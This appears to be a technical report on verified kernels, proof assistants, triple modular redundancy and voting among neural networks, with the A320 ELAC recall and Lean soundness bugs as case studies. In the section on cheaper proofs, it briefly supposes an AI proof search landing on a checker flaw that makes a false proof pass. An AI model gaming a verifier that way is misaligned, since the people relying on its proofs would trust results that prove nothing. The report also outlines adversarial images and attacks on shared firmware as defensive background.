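The seL4 developers use the compiler GCC to turn the C code into machine instructions. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and sometimes produces incorrect instructions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) records one such error in the code for a system call that a program uses to give up the processor. The developers use a separate set of tools to prove that the compiled kernel behaves like the C code, rather than trying to prove GCC correct. If GCC mistranslates part of the kernel, this proof should fail before anyone installs the result.

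The comparison removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, but other code remains. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the routines that manage the processor's caches. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as its formal model predicts, so they don't cover bits flipped by radiation.

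### Keeping programs apart

Code that correctly implements a bad specification is still bad, so the team also proved that the specification ensures integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation. Confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's data without authorisation, and availability means that it cannot deprive other programs of their resources. The C code refines the specification, so it has these properties too.

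seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each permit particular operations on one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network and its braking layer share a processor. The designers can give only the braking layer a capability for the memory addresses that control the motor. By the integrity theorem, the network then cannot command the motor directly, even if an attacker has replaced all of its code. This goes some way towards the assumption in Wan and colleagues' theorem that the controller has no other route to the actuators.

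Running the network on a graphics chip can break an assumption of the seL4 proofs. Graphics chips normally read and write memory directly, without going through the processor, and the proofs assume that any device that does this is absent or well behaved. Many computers have a separate unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the proofs covers it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. An engineer would therefore have to verify the driver that programs the graphics chip, or put the braking layer on its own processor.

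### Proving a time limit

A braking command that is correct but late can still end in a collision, and functional correctness does not limit how long the kernel takes. For that, engineers need a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on the time for any path through the code. Their tools find the branches and loops in the compiled program and work out the slowest combination, counting the slower side of each branch and multiplying the time for one pass of each loop by the greatest possible number of passes. *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, from the seL4 research group Trustworthy Systems, explains that the tools usually cannot find that maximum in the compiled program. The group solved this by proving loop limits for the C code and carrying them over to the compiled code.

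The seL4 kernel has had a complete bound on its worst-case execution time (WCET) on older Arm processors for about fifteen years, but the bound no longer applies because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take and the kernel has changed a great deal. In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) have made the analysis work again for RISC-V, an open processor design. So far they have used placeholder values, such as ten passes for every loop and three clock cycles for most instructions. With these values, the slowest kernel operation takes about 21 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds at one gigahertz. The researchers call these numbers "fairly meaningless" and expect to have sound instruction times in early 2027.

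Heiser's statement that his group has "re-established" the analysis is therefore true of the tool, but the group has not yet produced a usable limit. Until it does, anyone running a braking layer on seL4 has to measure the delays and add a margin. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels two metres further for each extra tenth of a second.

### What the proofs cost and which processors they cover

Heiser says the original proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Other accounts give about 20 person-years, including *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). The effort figures are compatible because Heiser leaves out work on frameworks that other projects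 could reuse. The later proofs have brought the total length to well over a million lines.

Heiser says that this was no more than the cost of conventional high-assurance software development, although he still considers it justified only for software with many uses. He reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that held for small programs, a constraint layer with a specification a tenth the size of seL4's would take a hundredth of the effort, or about six weeks for one person. That is surely too optimistic for a team that has never used a proof assistant, but it shows why engineers want the layer to be small.

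The proofs apply to particular versions of the kernel, called configurations, on particular processors. The table combines the Foundation's list, its later announcements, and Trustworthy Systems' account of the compiled code in *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor and configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
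| 32-bit Arm, standard | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Proved | Not reported | Not reported |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Not reported |
| 64-bit RISC-V, standard | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved in 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | Not reported | Not reported |
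| 64-bit Intel | Proved | Not reported | Not reported |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. Many vehicle computers have several cores, and the proof of a multi-core version is unfinished.

The mixed-criticality configurations matter most for a constraint layer that shares a processor with other software. They let a designer limit each program's processor time, for example by giving a network driver at most 2 microseconds in every 10. This leaves the braking layer enough time even if the driver misbehaves. In March 2026 Heiser expected the proof of this version to take until 2027. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* has since announced that the functional correctness proof is complete on RISC-V, and Sillitoe and colleagues date the announcement to June 2026. According to the notes for version 16.0.0, work on the mixed-criticality proofs uncovered several of the defects fixed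 in that release.

### A proved kernel is not a proved constraint layer

If the braking program with the 16-bit error ran on seL4, the kernel would protect it from every other program on the machine, but the braking program would still calculate a stopping distance of 48 cm. June Andronick, one of the leaders of the seL4 proofs, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that building on a verified configuration does not make the whole system verified. The designer also has to assign capabilities correctly when the system starts. For some configurations, a verified program assigns them from a written description, but the description can still be wrong.

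Proving the braking program correct is harder than it looks, because the program depends on the kernel. For example, it might call the kernel to wait for a new distance reading. A proof about the program would assume that the call returns only once the reading has arrived, and that the program's own variables have not changed in the meantime. Programmers expect both because the seL4 manual describes the call that way. But Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had proved that the kernel's abstract specification has these properties.

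Waiting is the difficult part to verify because the kernel may handle any number of requests from other programs before the message comes, and a proof must show that none of them disturbs the waiting program. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that covered calls that wait for another program. He reports that the proofs are almost complete for some motivating cases and expects the rest to be feasible. The missing step is much smaller than the original proof, but until someone completes it, a theorem about a constraint layer and a theorem about its kernel do not combine into a single theorem.

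### From the physical model to a running monitor

The argument that the vehicle stops in time uses distances, speeds and differential equations. None of these appears in the C code, which only manipulates bits. Somebody has to prove that the code enforces the condition the physical argument depends on.

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, derives that condition automatically. It belongs to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs like those in NASA's model of Simplex. An engineer first writes a model in which a controller chooses an acceleration u and the vehicle then moves for at most one period, over and over. The engineer proves in KeYmaera X that every run of this model is safe. ModelPlex then takes two states, x before a step and x⁺ after it, and works out when the model could have produced that step. In the prover's logic this is the formula

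⟨α⟩(x = x⁺),

which is true if at least one run of the program α leads from the present state to x⁺. Through a series of proved transformations, ModelPlex turns the formula into ordinary arithmetic that a program can evaluate in operation.

When α is the controller's part of the model, the result is a check on commands. If the delivery vehicle is still moving at the end of the period, the check accepts full braking and any other command u within the motor's limits that satisfies the stopping-distance inequality with u in place of a. This is the braking layer's rule, but nobody had to copy it by hand from the physical argument into the program. If the engineer changes the model, ModelPlex derives a new check.

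When α includes the motion, ModelPlex produces a check on the plant. Full braking at 6 m/s² should slow the vehicle from 20 to 19.4 m/s in a tenth of a second. If the measured speed is 19.7 m/s, the brakes are delivering only half the force in the model, and the check fails. The failure shows that the safety proof no longer applies, but only after the brakes have underperformed, and by then the vehicle may be too close to stop.

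VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, extends the chain to machine code. It generates a constraint layer from a proved KeYmaera X model and its ModelPlex checks. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then translates that layer into machine instructions. Under the accompanying theorem, the plant stays safe as long as the check on its motion keeps succeeding.

Rounding is one of the problems VeriPhy had to solve. At 20 m/s, the worst-case rule requires a distance of 36.356 m. If a program rounds every number down to whole centimetres, a measured distance of 36.352 m and the requirement both become 36.35 m, and the program lets the vehicle continue although it is 4 mm too close. VeriPhy stores each quantity as a pair of bounds and always compares the unfavourable ones. It would round the requirement up to 36.36 m and the distance down to 36.35 m, and brake.

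Four millimetres hardly matter on a road, but rounding errors can accumulate over a long calculation, and a theorem that ignored them would be false. The team also ran the generated code on a commodity ground robot. Their chain still relies on the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors, and on the processor. The chain covers the constraint layer, and seL4's proofs cover the software underneath. Joining the two would require the results about system calls that Sison is working on.

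### Where proved systems have failed

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of code the proofs don't cover.

On 22 July 2026, in version 16.0.0, the Foundation fixed a defect that it rated critical. A program on 32-bit Arm could keep a capability for a block of memory after removing the page table through which the processor reached that block. If the program then called the kernel to carry out cache maintenance on the block, the kernel did not check whether the block was still reachable. The processor raised a fault while running kernel code, and the whole system crashed. The defect affected all earlier versions that ran without support for virtual machines, including verified configurations.

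Four months before the fix, Heiser wrote that the proofs rule out "kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". They do so only under their assumptions, one of which was that cache maintenance does not affect the kernel's behaviour. The Foundation's list of assumptions explains that this is true if the kernel uses the cache operations correctly, and here it did not. Klein wrote in 2009 that the team had tested these operations instead of proving them, and suggested adding explicit conditions for the proof to establish. A condition that the memory must be reachable would probably have exposed the error. Designers of a constraint layer could add such conditions wherever an assumption about hardware holds only if the software uses the hardware correctly.

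The crash was less dangerous in practice than its rating suggests, because the usual frameworks for building fixed systems on seL4 don't give programs the capabilities needed to cause it. The proofs also assume that switching between programs works correctly, but the same release fixed a fault there that let one privileged program overwrite a processor register another was using. The most serious defect in the release let a malicious virtual machine and its manager run their own code with the kernel's full powers, but only in an unverified configuration for Intel-type processors.

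Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code that is part of verified configurations but isn't covered by the proofs. The Foundation thanked Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for reporting some of the issues and advised everyone to upgrade.

A test of lean-zip, a quite different program that compresses and decompresses files, had a similar result. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the theorems and documentation, so that nothing in the code showed it was verified, and then setting a Claude agent to attack it. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs. After more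 than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A malicious file can specify n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The sum then wraps round to 23, as the vehicle's squared speed did in 16 bits, and the program may write far more data than the 23 reserved bytes can hold.

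The other defect was in the code that lean-zip uses to read the archive's headers. Nobody had proved anything about this code. The headers of a 156-byte file can give the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size first.

Proof assistants can contain errors too. In 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few lines that the proof assistant Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. The lines exploited a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the logical definition returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original.

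Lean normally evaluates expressions by their definitions, but the command native_decide lets it run the compiled version and accept the answer. Trail of Bits used one method to prove that a piece of text was empty, and the other to prove that the same piece was a whole sentence. This contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof. A proof that uses the native_decide command also relies on the compiler being correct, and Lean lists this as an extra axiom when someone asks what a theorem depends on. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug. The developers fixed a related memory problem within about three hours and the mismatch within five days. Someone who receives a proof about firmware should therefore look at its list of axioms and, if possible, run it through an independent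 checker.

In all these cases the mistake was in something the proof assumed or something nobody had specified. The seL4 record alone would be weak evidence for this pattern, since the 17.0.0 audit looked specifically at code outside the proofs. The lean-zip test is stronger evidence because the agent didn't know which parts were verified. A 2011 experiment also supports the pattern. Researchers compiled randomly generated programs with many C compilers, including CompCert, which has a correctness proof. In about six years of processor time on CompCert, they found errors in its unverified front end, but none of the optimisation errors they found in every other compiler.

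### Cheaper proofs

Language models are making proofs much easier to write. They suit the task because a proof assistant checks their output, so nobody has to trust the model. GPT-4 had the best earlier result on seL4, proving 27 per cent of a selection of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained AutoReal, a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers, and it proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems from important parts of the seL4 project.

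He and colleagues proved 77.6 per cent of another set of seL4 theorems with a search method also called Stepwise. A language model suggests several next steps, Isabelle tries each of them, and the program repairs some of those that fail. Other tools then look for counterexamples and discard any line of argument that has one. The search continues from the most promising remaining state, and if it gets stuck, a conventional automatic prover tries to finish the proof. When experts worked with the system, they did 79.8 per cent less proof-writing on average.

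If that saving applied to all 11 person-years of the original seL4 proof, about 2.2 person-years would remain. But the test theorems come from a finished project, in which people had already decided what to prove and broken it into manageable pieces. AutoReal also receives the relevant definitions and earlier results with each theorem. For a new constraint layer, somebody would have to work all of this out.

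AI agents can now do some of that as well. The agents that built lean-zip wrote both the program and its proofs. Anthropic has published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. No person will read all of it, so confidence in the result depends on the checker and on the statement of the theorem. A system that searches hard for any proof the checker will accept might come across a flaw like the one Trail of Bits found, so independent checkers matter more as proofs become easier to produce.

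The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. A firmware specification is harder to check. Even the simplest abstract specification of seL4 has about 3,000 lines, and Heiser points out that no proof can show that a specification has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal.

The braking layer's specification only forbids commands that leave too little room to stop. A program that blocks every command meets this specification, but the vehicle never moves. If the specification mentions only obstacles ahead, a program can also meet it while letting the network reverse into a wall at full speed. If the distance sensor sits 60 cm behind the front bumper and the specification uses its reading uncorrected, the vehicle can hit an obstacle while the program still calculates 60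 cm of free road. An AI system could produce a valid proof in minutes that each of these programs meets its specification.

AI systems might help find gaps in the specification, for example by proposing situations it does not cover. Someone who knows the vehicle still has to decide what should happen in those situations. Engineers can also prove further properties of the specification, such as that it lets the vehicle drive normally on an empty road. Similarly, the seL4 developers still test their verified code to check whether the kernel they specified is the one they intended.

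## What does triple modular redundancy protect against?

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) is meant to protect against faults such as flipped bits, which a proof about firmware assumes don't happen. For example, a vehicle's speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 10100 in binary. If a particle flips the first bit, the stored value becomes 00100, which is 4, and a correct braking program then calculates a stopping distance of 2 m instead of 36.4 m.

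### Three copies and a vote

The majority voter can be a very simple circuit. For single bits a, b and c from the three copies, it computes

(a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ (a ∧ c),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If one copy holds 00100 and the other two hold 10100, the voter's output is 10100, and the vehicle drives on without interruption. Copies that work from slightly different measurements rarely agree exactly, so engineers then take the middle of the three values. One wildly wrong value can never be the middle one while the other two are close together.

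*A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that two copies can detect an error but not correct it, because nothing shows which copy is wrong. That may be enough for the delivery vehicle, which can brake whenever the copies disagree, but an aircraft needs the third copy. Flad and colleagues find that using more than three copies is usually not worthwhile. A cheaper alternative is to run the program three times on one processor, which masks a flipped bit but not a permanent processor failure.

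### The arithmetic of majority voting

The standard formula appears in Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, an IBM study of computers for space and military missions. Let R be the probability that one module works throughout a mission. Assume that modules fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system works if all three modules work, which has probability R³, or if exactly one fails, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). Together these give

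R_TMR = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

The gain in reliability over a single module is R_TMR − R = R(2R − 1)(1 − R), which is positive only if R is greater than 0.5. If each module is more likely to fail than to work, a majority of the three will probably fail.

Suppose a module fails at a constant rate λ of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average. The probability that it fails during a flight of t hours is F = 1 − e^(−λt), which is about 10⁻³ for a ten-hour flight. A system of three voting modules fails with probability 3F² − 2F³, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 300 times lower. This advantage shrinks as the flight gets longer.

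| Hours without repair | One module fails | Three voting modules fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 69% |

Without repair, a triplicated system has a shorter mean life than a single module. With three modules running, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average, or 3,333 hours. The system then needs both remaining modules, and one of them fails after a further 1/(2λ) on average, or 5,000 hours. The mean life is therefore 5/(6λ), or 8,333 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for a single module. TMR suits a flight between two inspections much better than a machine that runs for years without maintenance.

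### Voters and repair

The voter can also fail. If it is a hundred times less likely to fail than a module, it fails during the ten-hour flight with probability 10⁻⁵. This raises the total risk from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Lyons and Vanderkulk used three voters, each feeding one of the three modules in the next stage. A broken voter then gives bad input to only one module, and the next vote corrects the result.

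They also divided the computer into many small modules and voted after each one, so that two faults would defeat it only if they hit copies of the same small module. If the whole computer has reliability R₀ and consists of m equally reliable modules, its triplicated version has reliability

(3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m))^m.

Their example was a computer that must run for as long as its own mean life. A single computer has a 37 per cent chance of this. Triplicating the whole computer lowers the chance to 31 per cent, but dividing it into 60 modules and triplicating each one raises it to 95 per cent. Using too many modules can reduce reliability, because every module needs voters, which can also fail. With voters that are 99.9 per cent reliable, the best result was 98.8 per cent, using 1,000 modules and six times the original equipment. About 67 modules reached 95 per cent with 3.2 times the original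 equipment.

Engineers can carry all three channels through to the actuator that moves the machine, for example with three motors on one shaft, where any two can overpower the third. Otherwise, a single part follows the last vote, and it has to be very reliable or fail harmlessly, like a brake that closes when the power goes off.

Three copies can outvote one faulty copy, but usually not two, so somebody or something must repair the first before a second fails. If a repair takes 1/μ hours on average, the mean life becomes

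(5λ + μ)/(6λ²).

Without repair, μ is zero and the formula again gives 5/(6λ). If repairs take an hour, it gives nearly 17 million hours, about 2,000 times as long.

A flipped bit doesn't damage the chip, so software can fix it by writing the correct value back. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how this worked in the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which he helped develop. The software kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. When one copy no longer matched, the software restored it from another and counted the corruption. The inverted copy probably also helps detect faults that write the same pattern everywhere, such as all zeros, because the copies then no longer match.

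The right interval between such checks depends on how often bits flip. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar data centre, cites an estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte in aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. Radiation at cruising altitude was then nearly ten times its normal level, which suggests about six errors per hour per gigabyte on an ordinary day. At that lower rate, if three copies each use one megabyte, the chance that upsets hit two of them during a ten-hour flight is about 1 per cent. If the software compares and restores the copies every second, the chance that two are corrupt at once during the flight falls to about 3 in 10 million. Many of these flips would be harmless because they hit data that the program never reads again.

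After a crashed processor restarts, it has to fetch the current data from the other two, or its outputs will keep differing from theirs.

### Failures that the copies share

All these figures assume that copies fail independently, but three processors in one box may share a power supply, a cooling fan and a faulty batch of components. On a chip, one particle can flip several neighbouring bits. Flad and colleagues list such multi-bit upsets as an unsolved problem for chips with features smaller than 28 nanometres, and recommend placing the copies apart.

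Engineers usually estimate the effect of common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of each module's failures hits all the copies at once, while the rest occur independently. For small probabilities,

F_TMR ≈ βF + 3((1 − β)F)².

With F = 10⁻³ and β = 2 per cent, shared failures contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ and independent ones 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The total is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly eight times the figure without shared failures. Using five copies with a majority vote would reduce the independent part to about 10⁻⁸ but leave the shared part at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Under this model, neither more copies nor faster repair can make the system more than 1/β (here 50) times as reliable as one module.

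The result therefore depends mainly on β, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Engineers can estimate it with a scoring scheme in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The scores depend on factors such as physical separation and differences between the copies, and give values of β from about 0.5 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the example system would be only ten times better than a single module, so a designer who claims more than that has to defend the estimate of β.

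β is effectively 1 for a design error in the program, such as the braking program's 16-bit error. An error of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket's two inertial reference units, one active and one a backup, had identical hardware and software. The backup shut down when a number was too large to fit in 16 bits, and the active unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later.

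### When healthy copies disagree

Voting also depends on healthy copies receiving the same input. If the distance sensor's output circuit is failing, one processor may read 36.2 m and call for braking while another reads 36.6 m and does not. With three processors, there is still a majority. But the software that manages the copies may classify the processor that disagrees as broken and switch it off, even though it is healthy. If the remaining two processors then disagree, there is no majority.

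NASA had a similar problem in May 2008 while preparing the space shuttle for mission STS-124. One of its four main computers disagreed with the other three, and seconds later another disagreed with the remaining two. During troubleshooting, those two disagreed with each other as well. All four computers were healthy, and the cause was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to all of them, as the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll recounts in *Murphy Was an Optimist* (2010).

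Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if it looks different to different observers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. To reach agreement when f participants are faulty, a system needs at least 3f + 1 participants in total, so it needs four to tolerate one fault.

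To see why three are too few, suppose that A sends an order to B and C, which then exchange reports of what they received. B receives "brake" from A, but C reports that A's order was "continue". Either C is faulty and misreported the order, or A is faulty and sent different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. B has to follow A's order if C is faulty, so it also brakes when A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C continues when A is faulty, and the two healthy participants do opposite things.

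Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. B, C and D exchange reports of what A sent them, and each takes the majority. If A is faulty, all three work from the same three reports and reach the same answer. If one of the receivers is faulty, each healthy receiver still gets the true order from both A and the other healthy receiver, which is two of its three reports.

On the delivery vehicle, three processors can be enough because the sensor counts as the fourth participant. Each processor sends its reading to the other two, and all three use the middle value. This no longer works if each sensor is wired to only one processor, because that processor becomes the sender and leaves only two receivers. Designers can then add a fourth processor or use digital signatures, which let the processors detect when a receiver misreports a message. The exchange only ensures that healthy processors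 use the same reading, which may still be wrong.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) preliminary report, reproduced on the website NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

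Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The A320 uses two ELACs instead of TMR, each with two units that calculate separately and compare their results. If the units disagree, that ELAC gives up control and another computer takes over, so one flipped bit should cause only a quick change of computer. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during such a change. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which identified ELAC 2 as the cause, and the airline replaced that computer.

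Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines the same day, identified the vulnerability in one hardware type, ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. Earlier software on the same hardware was not affected. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

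Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, report that about 6,000 aircraft were affected. Airlines had to return both ELACs to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight with passengers. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 aircraft on the US register needed the change, at three hours' work each. SIDC reports that by 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed it.

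L104 was itself a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among changes that make flight envelope protection more available. This protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude, much as a constraint layer does. Hepher of Reuters also reports that Thales, which makes the ELAC, said the function in question ran on software it was not responsible for.

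The evidence that radiation caused this dive is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested several explanations on a simulator containing real aircraft components and ruled out all but a single-event upset. The radiation probably did not come from the sun. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, point out that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude that day, and SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible source. If normal radiation caused the upset, the computers were at risk on every flight, not only during solar storms.

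The NTSB has not yet published a final report. According to its preliminary report, Airbus identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". In July, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still uses the word "possible" about the ELAC's malfunction. The directive keeps the ban on L104 and allows airlines to install suitable later versions.

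None of these documents explains why L104 was vulnerable. Daniels suspects that it introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked enough protection for critical data, such as storing it three times. He says this is a guess. It is consistent with the same hardware being safe with older software, but so are other explanations, for example that the computers detected the error but took too long to hand over control. If Daniels is right, the redundant hardware worked as designed but did not cover the new functions. Whether or not he is right, engineers who update a triplicated constraint layer should check that every new output passes through the voter.

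### Different processors and different programs

Identical copies can fail together, so one remedy is to make them different, as the Boeing 777 does with its hardware. Yeh (1996), a Boeing engineer, describes the design in *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer*. The aircraft has three primary flight computers, each with three lanes that use different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. A different compiler translates the program for each type of processor. One lane in each computer issues commands while the other two monitor it, and the aircraft uses the middle value of the three computers' outputs. An error in one processor's design should therefore affect only one lane per computer, and the other two can detect it.

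All nine lanes run the same source program. Boeing had originally planned for three teams to write separate versions, but the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that their work was no longer independent, so Boeing decided to concentrate on getting one program right. This design would work well with a proof about source code. Engineers would have to verify only one program, and the different compilers and processors guard against compiler and processor errors, which such a proof doesn't cover.

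N-version programming means writing several programs from one specification and voting on their results. How much this improves reliability depends on how often the programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

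Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as often as independent failures would predict, and on some inputs as many as eight failed. The programmers had not copied from each other, but they made mistakes on the same difficult cases, and sometimes quite different mistakes caused failures on the same input.

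Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Independent failures would give only E[θ]². The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult, and positive otherwise.

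Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are difficult and that a program fails on each of these with probability 0.1, but never on the others. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, a majority of three such programs would fail on about 3 inputs in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³), or 280 in a million. Voting therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6, compared with more than 300 if failures were independent.

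Avizienis, who helped introduce N-version programming, objected that the experiment did not follow the strict rules he recommended for specifying the task and separating the teams. Students' programs may also be a poor guide to professional work. Writing several versions still helped in the experiment, where majorities of three failed much less often on average than single programs. But the results refute the assumption that versions fail independently, so their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied.

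Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that versions built by teams using deliberately different methods could, in principle, fail together even less often than independent ones, because an input that is difficult for one method may be easy for another. But Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody can confirm independence at the levels aviation requires, because testing for joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system. One machine would need to run for about 114,000 years to observe a failure that occurs once in a billion hours.

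### Voting among neural networks

Voting among three copies of one trained network protects only against faults in the processors that run them. The copies normally give the same answer to the same image, so voting cannot correct the error when they all mistake a white lorry for the sky. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe correlated and design-level faults as common in learned components, and say that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to them.

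Engineers can instead train several networks separately and take a vote of their outputs, which some researchers call N-version machine learning. The networks may start from different random weights, have different architectures or learn from different examples. Combining them usually improves accuracy, but their mistakes overlap. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that images altered to make one network misclassify them often caused errors in others too, including networks trained on separate sets of examples. An attacker may therefore need access to only one of the three networks, or to none.

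Different models also tend to make the same mistakes when no one is attacking them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that image classifiers with quite different architectures tended to fail on the same images, though their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

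Majority voting helps much less when the networks tend to misread the same images. Suppose three networks each misread 5 per cent of images. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 0.7 per cent. If half of each network's errors were on images that all three misread, and the rest were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 2.7 per cent. Unanimous errors are also the hardest to notice, because engineers often use disagreement between networks as a warning that an image is unfamiliar.

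Greater differences in training help the vote catch errors. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared many image classifiers and found that those trained by very different methods made less similar errors than those that differed only in architecture. One network might learn from labelled photographs, for example, and another from pictures with captions. Engineers can measure how often networks make the same errors on a set of test images, but the result holds only for images of that kind. Low sun on a wet road could still mislead every network in the vote if none had met it in training, or if it dazzled the one camera they all share. Bansal and colleagues therefore favour redundancy between different algorithms or types of sensor, such as a network paired with a conventional program that detects obstacles by laser.

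## Do proofs and voting resist tampering?

Voting among three processors works because they rarely fail together by chance. But an attack that takes over one of the braking layer's processors will almost certainly work on the other two, because they run the same firmware. All three then output the same wrong answer, and the voter passes it on.

An attacker can also choose when to corrupt data. Comparing and restoring three copies every second is enough against random upsets, but an attacker may well corrupt two copies between checks. Attacking something the copies share may be even easier. Flad and colleagues warn that a single faulty voter can make the whole system fail, and the same is true of a shared power supply or clock. The update channel is the most convenient target, since its purpose is to put new firmware on all three processors.

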